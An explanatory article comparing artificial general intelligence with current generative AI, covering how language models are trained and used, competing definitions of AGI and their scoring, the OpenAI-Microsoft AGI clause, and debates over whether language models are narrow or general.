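# Artificial general intelligence and today's generative AI: what separates them, and whether the remaining obstacles are engineering problems

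## What the words mean: narrow AI, generative AI, AGI and "engineering problem"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do most of the intellectual work a person can. Generative AI means models that learn patterns from large datasets and produce text, images, code or other content. The best known are language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People disagree about whether language models already amount to AGI, will grow into it, or lack something essential. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Among those who think AGI has not arrived, some hold that only engineering work remains, while others expect it to require new ideas.

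### A chess engine and a language model

Narrow AI is a system that does well only at the task or domain its makers built or trained it for. The standard example is a chess engine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible sequences of moves and scored the positions they led to. It could not summarise a letter, because the program represented only chess. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book from the mid-2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel also count programs for medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as narrow, and grant that some were extremely successful.

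A language model also starts with a single task, predicting the next piece of text, but that text covers many subjects. A model that predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook, a court judgment or a commentary on a chess game does better if it has learned some chemistry, law or chess. And because its input is language, a user can describe a new task to it, including one that the developers never thought of. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that this made even the first large language models general. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objected that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first.

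Their disagreement is easier to follow if we separate how general a system is from how good it is, as Musser does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them almost anything. We can therefore infer little about a system's breadth from a superhuman score in one subject, and a clumsy answer does not prove that a system is narrow.

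### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers train the network by giving it examples and letting an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong, rather than by writing rules for it to follow. Training happens in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders know little about how developers carry out these stages for the most advanced models. The chipmaker NVIDIA is more open than most developers, and its paper *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how it trained one of its models.

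Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training then raises the probability of the token that really came next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to maximise as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

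Here θ stands for the weights, x for a text of T tokens drawn from the training data, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. A position adds about −0.1 to the sum if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, and about −2.3 if it gave it 0.1, so the sum falls most where the model gave other tokens most of the probability. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, emphasising variety in the first 15 trillion and quality in the last 5 trillion. It then trained the model further so that it could take in a million tokens at once, a limit called the context window.

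The result is a base model, which continues text well but may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Some developers now add a stage called midtraining, with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of software work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open version of this stage and reports that 500 billion such tokens raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 3.8 points.

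Instruction training, or supervised fine-tuning, comes next and trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The objective is nearly the same as before, except that only the response tokens count toward the loss.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check when answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Turing (1950), who proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child, noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their number allows. A single mark at the end of a long task gives little information about which step went wrong, while pretraining supplies a correction at every token. That helps explain why developers use rewards to refine a model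 that has already learned a great deal. NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks. It also trained more than ten specialist models and used them to guide Nemotron token by token on its own attempts, which brought their skills into one general model.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still adapt to instructions and examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. On its own, though, it only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness passes the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the input, and the cycle repeats until the work is done. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several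 models with web access and other components.

Developers increasingly train the model with the harness in place. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes training one model inside several versions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers excluded failures caused by harness faults from the learning signal. People who disagree about what AI lacks are sometimes talking about different systems. Someone who says that "the AI" cannot remember last week's work may mean the bare model or the model with a harness that keeps notes.

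### Where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build general-purpose thinking machines. Projects with this aim failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to problems in single domains, according to the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007, since updated). The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a 1997 paper about weapons, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which describes systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

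The paper had little influence on the vocabulary. The term spread from a separate source, which Ben Goertzel describes first-hand in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors also decided against "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a label for programs as good as Deep Blue. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), went on sale in November 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop that year, and the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

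From the start, people used the name AGI partly to criticize the rest of the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to people who thought single-task projects such as Deep Blue had made the field lose sight of its goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thought the name disparaged everyone else's research as frivolous, and pointed out that work on games later helped the whole field advance. In the 2010s, as neural networks improved, large companies began to present their results as steps towards AGI. Wang complains that many people now treat AGI and language models as the same thing. The founding group did not equate the two. Its members pursued approaches from formal logic to simulated evolution, and Pennachin and Goertzel allowed that AGI might come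 from methods unrelated to any in their book.

### Three grades of obstacle

Any estimate of how far off AGI is depends on what kind of work remains. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances in AI into three grades. The lowest is ordinary, incremental research and engineering. The middle grade is what they call a standard breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models. The highest is a paradigm shift that reshapes the field, as pretraining did.

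The growth of the context window, one of the main improvements Khoja and Hiscott found between GPT-4 and GPT-5, is a fair example of ordinary work. It took effort and money, but developers knew the method, which was to train the model further on longer texts and fix what broke. NVIDIA scheduled the extension of Nemotron's context window to a million tokens as a phase of the project.

The breakthrough in reasoning models came in 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Earlier models mostly went straight to an answer. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps first, and they use more computing power on each question. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and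 invented a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning models were a new method that changed what every large developer did next, though how much they show about the limits of scale is a separate question.

Khoja and Hiscott name pretrained transformers as the paradigm shift. The transformer is the network design behind most current models. It uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each part of the input matters for each prediction. Before pretraining became standard, a team building a translator and a team building a spam filter would typically each collect labelled examples and train a separate model. Afterwards, both could start from the same base model. The shift also changed what data researchers needed and which problems they thought worth working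 on.

### Why people disagree about what counts as engineering

The grades are clear enough for past advances but much harder to apply in advance, because a solved problem looks easier than it was. In hindsight, the first reasoning models can be described as engineering, since they used more computing power and known methods: reinforcement learning and language models both existed well before 2024. But nobody could have got the same result in 2022 just by hiring more engineers, because nobody had shown which combination would work.

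The opposite error is to treat a problem as engineering when it still needs a new idea. The Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, set out to give a computer common sense by having trained staff type in facts and rules in a logical language. The method was settled, and only labour seemed to remain. The project produced a useful database, but Pennachin and Goertzel judged that it covered only a small part of the knowledge a mind needs. In 1950 Turing had similarly called the problem "mainly one of programming". He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which it must pass for a person in written conversation. He calculated that sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years, though he hoped for a faster method. Even at four binary digits each, Nemotron's weights take up about two thousand times as much space,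 and no programmer wrote them. Turing also suggested building a simple machine that learns, which proved the better guess, but it took decades to find out how to build one that learned enough.

Part of the disagreement is over what "engineering problem" means. Pennachin and Goertzel called AGI "merely an engineering problem" while admitting that no approach had yet been very successful. They were contrasting AGI with a perpetual motion machine, so they meant only that no law of physics forbids it. *AGI Systems*, a textbook chapter, uses a stronger sense, in which AGI is mainly a matter of integrating components and does not depend on a new algorithm. But its list of components includes mechanisms for continuous learning, and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning among the open problems of basic science, whose timing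 is hard to predict. If a component does not exist yet, developing it is still a research problem, even when the overall job is called integration. A narrower definition is more useful than either of these, in which an engineering problem is an obstacle that known methods can overcome with more work, computing power, data or integration.

Even then, "known" covers several degrees of confidence, and Khoja and Hiscott's reasoning contains at least three. On sound, they point to a start-up, Sesame AI, whose voice models outperformed those of the largest companies, so a working method existed and the large companies had only to give it priority. On lasting memory, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who spoke of many ideas close to present ones that "could perhaps" do the job. That is a promising plan, and they class the problem as needing a breakthrough. On intuitive physics,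 the best models they cite did only slightly better than chance at telling possible videos from impossible ones, yet they expect ordinary engineering to bring large gains because general progress tends to raise every score. That confidence may well be justified, but it rests on a trend rather than an identified method, so it deserves less weight than confidence in a tested method.

It also matters who is making the judgment. Adam Khoja helped write the definition of AGI that the article uses to measure the gaps, and a different definition would produce a different list. Pennachin and Goertzel were building their own AGI system when they called the problem engineering, and they warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy". Someone close to the work may know of results that outsiders have not seen, but may also have money or a reputation at stake.

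The question for each remaining obstacle is whether it requires ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough or a paradigm shift. Any answer has to include who gave it and what evidence they have.

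## Definitions of AGI and what each would count

How far away AGI is depends on how it is defined. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models already qualified, because they could attempt so many kinds of task. At the strict end, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires an AI to outperform the smartest people at every human cognitive skill. The definitions in between differ on which tasks matter, which people to use for comparison, and whether the system has to keep learning. Switching to a looser definition may therefore remove an obstacle without any change in the machines.

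### A formula for intelligence in general

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a robot. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is any system that receives information and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is a game or world that responds to those actions with new information and a numerical reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The agent's universal intelligence,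 Υ(π), is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by 2 to the power −K(μ).

An environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we would not call that the intelligent answer. The measure also separates narrow systems from general ones. IBM's Deep Blue earns a high reward in the chess environment and very little anywhere else, so its total is tiny.

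Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest one for the job, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs in advance. A tester who finds a short program therefore knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually cannot prove that nothing shorter exists. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating a modified score by replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time, then testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments.

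The choice of weights is a separate problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. In practice, the environments people care about are also rarely simple. If a hospital ward took only 1,000 bits to describe, its weight would still be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, so success there would hardly affect the total. The scale also has no mark for human level. It is now used mainly in theoretical work. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the theory to describe the far end of machine intelligence, well beyond AGI.

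### Levels of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by DeepMind researchers again including Legg, proposes a scale closer to everyday use. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Both narrow and general systems can reach any of these levels, but a general system has to do so on most cognitive tasks.

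On this scale Deep Blue is Exceptional but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but fell below that level on most other tasks. They think Competent AGI, the next level up, best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI. That level requires the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, but it does not require a body.

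Passing a broad set of tests at the median would be evidence for Competent AGI, and failing many ordinary tasks would be evidence against it. But Morris and colleagues did not say which tests to include or what share a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the scale has five levels of performance but only two of generality. A system that handles half of all office work must be classed as either narrow, like Deep Blue, or general, like a person. The learning requirement is also ambiguous. A language model can pick up a new procedure from its input and lose it when the conversation ends, and its rating could depend on whether that counts as learning a skill.

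*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks, then report what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill. The difference is large for specialised work. Most adults do not program, so a model that writes better code than 90% of all adults may still be worse than the median programmer. The proposal is unfinished. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical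 systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The OpenAI charter and the Microsoft contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing this would require listing the kinds of work people pay for, deciding how much each counts, and comparing the AI, working largely unsupervised, with the people who do that work now. The choices made at each step could change the result. For example, surgery would count for more if work were weighted by wages rather than hours. The definition also doesn't specify whether the AI must beat an average worker or a very good one. Morris and colleagues match it to their Exceptional level, which is far stricter than Competent.

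It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition covers physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value, and that a test of economic value seems to require people to deploy the system. For example, a system might be able to argue a case in court but be legally barred from doing so.

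The economic value of work also changes as machines take it over. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at tasks that account for 60% of all wages. Those tasks become cheap, people move into other work, and ten years later the same tasks account for only 20% of what employers spend. The system would no longer meet OpenAI's definition, even though it had lost no ability. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to choose a fixed reference year.

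For several years these ambiguities had financial consequences, because AGI was a condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in 2019. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the "AGI clause" would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built a system that met the charter definition. The two companies also reportedly treated AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions too. A profit test is easy to check, but it measures sales and costs as well as ability.

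The companies weakened the clause before they removed it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would still have stopped making revenue payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

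OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. The Irish Times describes the licence as continuing after 2032, but it doesn't depend on AGI in either account. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. Declaring AGI has no effect under these terms. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". With billions of dollars at stake, both companies preferred fixed dates to a definition they might have to argue over.

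### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues measure mental abilities instead of economic results. They count a system as AGI if it is at least equal to a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They specify tasks and give examples, but do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time. They gave two OpenAI models these scores:

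| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

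Most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning, and handling images and sound. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tests for this include recalling yesterday's conversation and applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Both also scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score.

The total can make a serious gap look small. Suppose a system has full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage. With each ability marked out of 100, the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, are

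$$\frac{9\times100+0}{10}=90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(100^{9}\times 0\right)^{1/10}=0$$

Hendrycks and colleagues raise the 90% case themselves, say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should penalise uneven scores, because a system that cannot remember is not general, however good it is at mathematics.

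The geometric mean, however, overreacts to changes near zero. If the system's memory score rises from 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63, while the ordinary average moves only from 90 to 90.1. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces the zero with a floor of one millionth. A floor ten thousand times smaller would lower the result to about 6%, and with no floor it would be zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of means from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Those figures also depend on the floor and the range, so the full list of ten scores is more informative than any of the averages.

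It is also unclear how well tests designed for humans work on machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that IQ tests are based on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. A computer running such programs could score respectably and be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by rewording questions and by treating success on any one dataset as insufficient. The choice of tests also affects a system's ability profile. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used a different set of tests and estimated that action planning was among the weakest abilities of several AI systems. By contrast, GPT-5 had earned the only point that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to planning.

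The software around a model, called its harness, also complicates the scoring. A model that cannot store memories can still search notes that the harness keeps, or reread a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs are an inefficient substitute for memory that fails on tasks needing weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it. Better software may be enough to close the gap if notes count as memory; otherwise, developers need a model that learns lastingly from experience.

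### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. An AI system just above an AGI threshold would look much like one just below it. Businesses would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments would have to set rules, all of which took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. They conclude that we could recognise a transformative system only in retrospect.

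Many people who study AGI accept part of this. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI because they did not want to treat it as a single endpoint, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of large changes may be more likely than one sudden step. The main disagreement is over speed. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and far more people could afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that other obstacles slow adoption more than price does, since a hospital still has to decide who is liable for an AI's mistakes even when the AI is nearly free.

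Their argument is weakest where a developer can use a new system without waiting for anyone else. For example, an AI company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that could do all AI research and development alone. That threshold might matter a great deal even if the AGI threshold does not, and a system could reach one before the other.

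In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a future version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that could search the web and use tools. This version would have the same design but be much more competent. It could always find the right information online, and would download a chess program if asked to play chess. They thought building it would take only engineering and more training. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but it still could not acquire new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it. So the claim that only engineering remains could be true if AGI is defined by completing tasks and false if the definition requires lasting learning.

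### Whether there is a general intelligence to measure

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has a more basic objection, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. In Gopnik's view, people have many abilities, some of which conflict. Young children explore widely and try unlikely possibilities, which helps them learn how an unfamiliar toy works. Adults are better at pursuing a known goal efficiently. If being good at one makes a mind worse at the other, a single scale of intelligence misses something important about both.

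*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) replies that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence from intelligence testing, which they call g. It rests on a finding, also cited by Fourati, that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. This is good evidence that human test scores are correlated, but it does not show that a single mechanism produces them. It also tells us little about machines, whose abilities need not be correlated in the same way. GPT-5, for example, had perfect marks in mathematics but scored as unable to remember yesterday's conversation, a combination few people would have.

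Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) offer a better reply in *On the Measure of a Model*. They propose measuring generality, defined as a system's expected performance across a range of tasks, without assuming any underlying intelligence. We can find out whether someone plays handball, badminton and polo well without believing in a single athletic ability that explains all three. Dhar and colleagues add that an average is not enough, because one system may fail on easy tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest.

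A machine could do the range of mental work that people do even if no single faculty produced it all, so Gopnik's objection does not rule out AGI. The objection still applies to measuring AGI with a single score, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and no fact of nature determines those choices.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rates very differently under these definitions. The table assumes that Astra is at least as good as GPT-5 on each of the ten abilities and that its weights stay fixed after training. It leaves out François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills and has its own tests.

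| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes. Language models already qualified in 2023. | Whether attempting many tasks is enough without doing them reliably. |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict. The exact score is not computable and the scale has no pass mark. | An agreed approximation, and a human score to compare with. Astra would almost certainly beat Deep Blue. |
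| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least Emerging AGI, and plausibly Competent AGI. | Which tasks count, and whether learning within one conversation counts as learning a skill. |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | A profile instead of a yes or no. | Results from new, unpublished tests, with adults taking the same ones. |
| OpenAI's charter | Not established. | A comparison across most paid work, with little supervision. If physical work counts, Astra has to win at much more of the rest. |
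| Average of ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No. Its score is between 57% and 90% if it stores no lasting memories, and AGI requires 100%. | Whether notes kept by the harness count as memory. |
| Geometric mean of the same abilities (Fourati) | No. Its score is 0 if memory storage is 0. | The same question about notes. Even 1% on memory would allow a score of up to 63%. |
| The reported $100 billion profit test | No test of the model's abilities could settle it. | OpenAI's accounts, and which profits count. |
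| The Microsoft agreement | The question no longer arises. | Nothing, since the April 2026 terms do not depend on AGI. |

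## Whether a language model is narrow or general: adaptability and transfer

Introductions to AGI often define it by contrast with language models. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), for example, describes AGI as a system that would learn across many domains and adapt to new tasks much like a person, which implies that current models do not. Other writers call language models narrow. If a narrow system does well only at what its makers built or trained it for, we can test the claim by giving a model a task that nobody trained it to do.

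### Three ways to take on a new task

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of finding "equiantonyms", pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model could take on this task through retraining, in-context learning or tools.

To retrain the model, a developer collects perhaps a few thousand correct pairs and trains the model on them, adjusting its weights until it tends to complete a pair correctly. The model then has the skill in every later conversation. But someone has to gather the examples and pay for the training, and the new weights may make the model worse at other tasks.

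In-context learning needs only a description of the task in the input, perhaps with a few examples. The task might be to produce pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "rich" and "poor". The model predicts each new word from all the text before it, including the description, so the same weights that would otherwise continue a recipe produce these pairs. The skill lasts only while the description remains in the input. The model may miscount letters because it receives text as tokens, not individual letters.

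With tools, the model can write a short program that picks out the pairs of equal length from a list of opposites, and the harness runs the program. The model still has to supply the opposites or look them up, but the counting is exact. If the harness saves the program, the model can use it again later.

In-context learning makes no lasting change to a model, but it is often more flexible than retraining. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) tested what pretrained models could infer from the same information when it was supplied either in the input or through further training. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from information in the input. Retrained models typically have difficulty with reversals. For example, a model that has learned the name of someone's mother may fail to name the mother's child. Retrained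 models in the study did manage reversals in some cases, when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Lampinen and Chaudhry also improved retraining by having the model draw inferences in context first and adding those to the training data.

### The case that language models are general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig contrast language models with programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections in the 1970s, and SYSTRAN, which translated text. In their view, training one network on many tasks doesn't make it general if engineers chose all the tasks in advance. They find language models general in five respects: topics, tasks, types of input, languages, and the ability to follow instructions for new tasks. The last matters most to their argument because it covers any task a user can describe. They limit the claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in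 words, with measurable results.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text leads to such breadth because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. He also treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so in his view a model that produces a poor list of equiantonyms is still general. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, also concluded that current models are AGI by reasonable standards.

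In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) placed the 2023 essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Marcus has also said that language models have no idea what they are saying. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject such criticism if it means that an AGI must work in a particular way, regardless of what it can do, but they accept criticism that predicts a failure, because it can be tested.

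Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that exam results are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually handle related legal work, but if a model passes, its developer may have tuned it closely to that type of question. A model's high score could come from general ability or from familiarity with the test.

### Who does the adapting

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that language models can do a huge variety of tasks but still calls them mostly narrow. Kriuk defines a system as narrow if a person has to adapt it whenever its circumstances require different behaviour, however many tasks it can do. For example, a company that uses a language model for customer service employs people to write its prompts, choose which documents it sees and revise both when the products change. Kriuk counts all of this as human adaptation.

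Kriuk also proposes an adaptivity index:

$$\alpha=\left(1-\frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

Here h is the average number of settings people must choose for the system to work on a task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and a general system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs no settings chosen by people and matches the specialist scores 1.

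Deciding what to count is difficult. A language model needs one sentence of explanation to start listing equiantonyms. If that sentence counts as one setting, the model should score well on the index, but it is still narrow by the definition because a person typed the sentence. Elsewhere in the book, Kriuk lists in-context learning among the ways a system can reconfigure itself. On that reading, the user only stated the goal and the model did the adapting. New employees also have to be told what their job is, and we don't call them narrow for that reason. The book is a conceptual proposal with no new experiments, so it doesn't measure how much of the adapting people do in practice.

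### How much a model has to read

Joscha Bach objected that language models need the whole internet, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person. Language models are trained on vastly more words than a person encounters, although estimates of the human figure vary. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on a child's amount of text, puts it at under 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same study of children to a figure of 100 million to 1 billion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million for a college-aged adult.

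*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the child's 100 million words with the training data of Pythia-160M, a very small research model. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 230 billion words at 1.3 tokens per word, which is 2,300 times as much. It still picked the grammatical sentence from a pair only 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the same rate of tokens per word, the 20 trillion tokens NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra come to about 15 trillion words, roughly 150,000 times the child's 100 million and 15,000 times even the highest estimate. These ratios are rough, since much of a large model's training data is code and other material that no child hears.

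Children also learn from more than words. They see and handle the things people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. One way to examine this difference is to train models on the words children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar but gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. We would expect this if children get much of their knowledge from sources other than words. But the missing sights and sounds may not explain everything. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) covers 180 small models, each trained on 24 million words, and reports that children get better at learning words as they go along in a way that the models do not.

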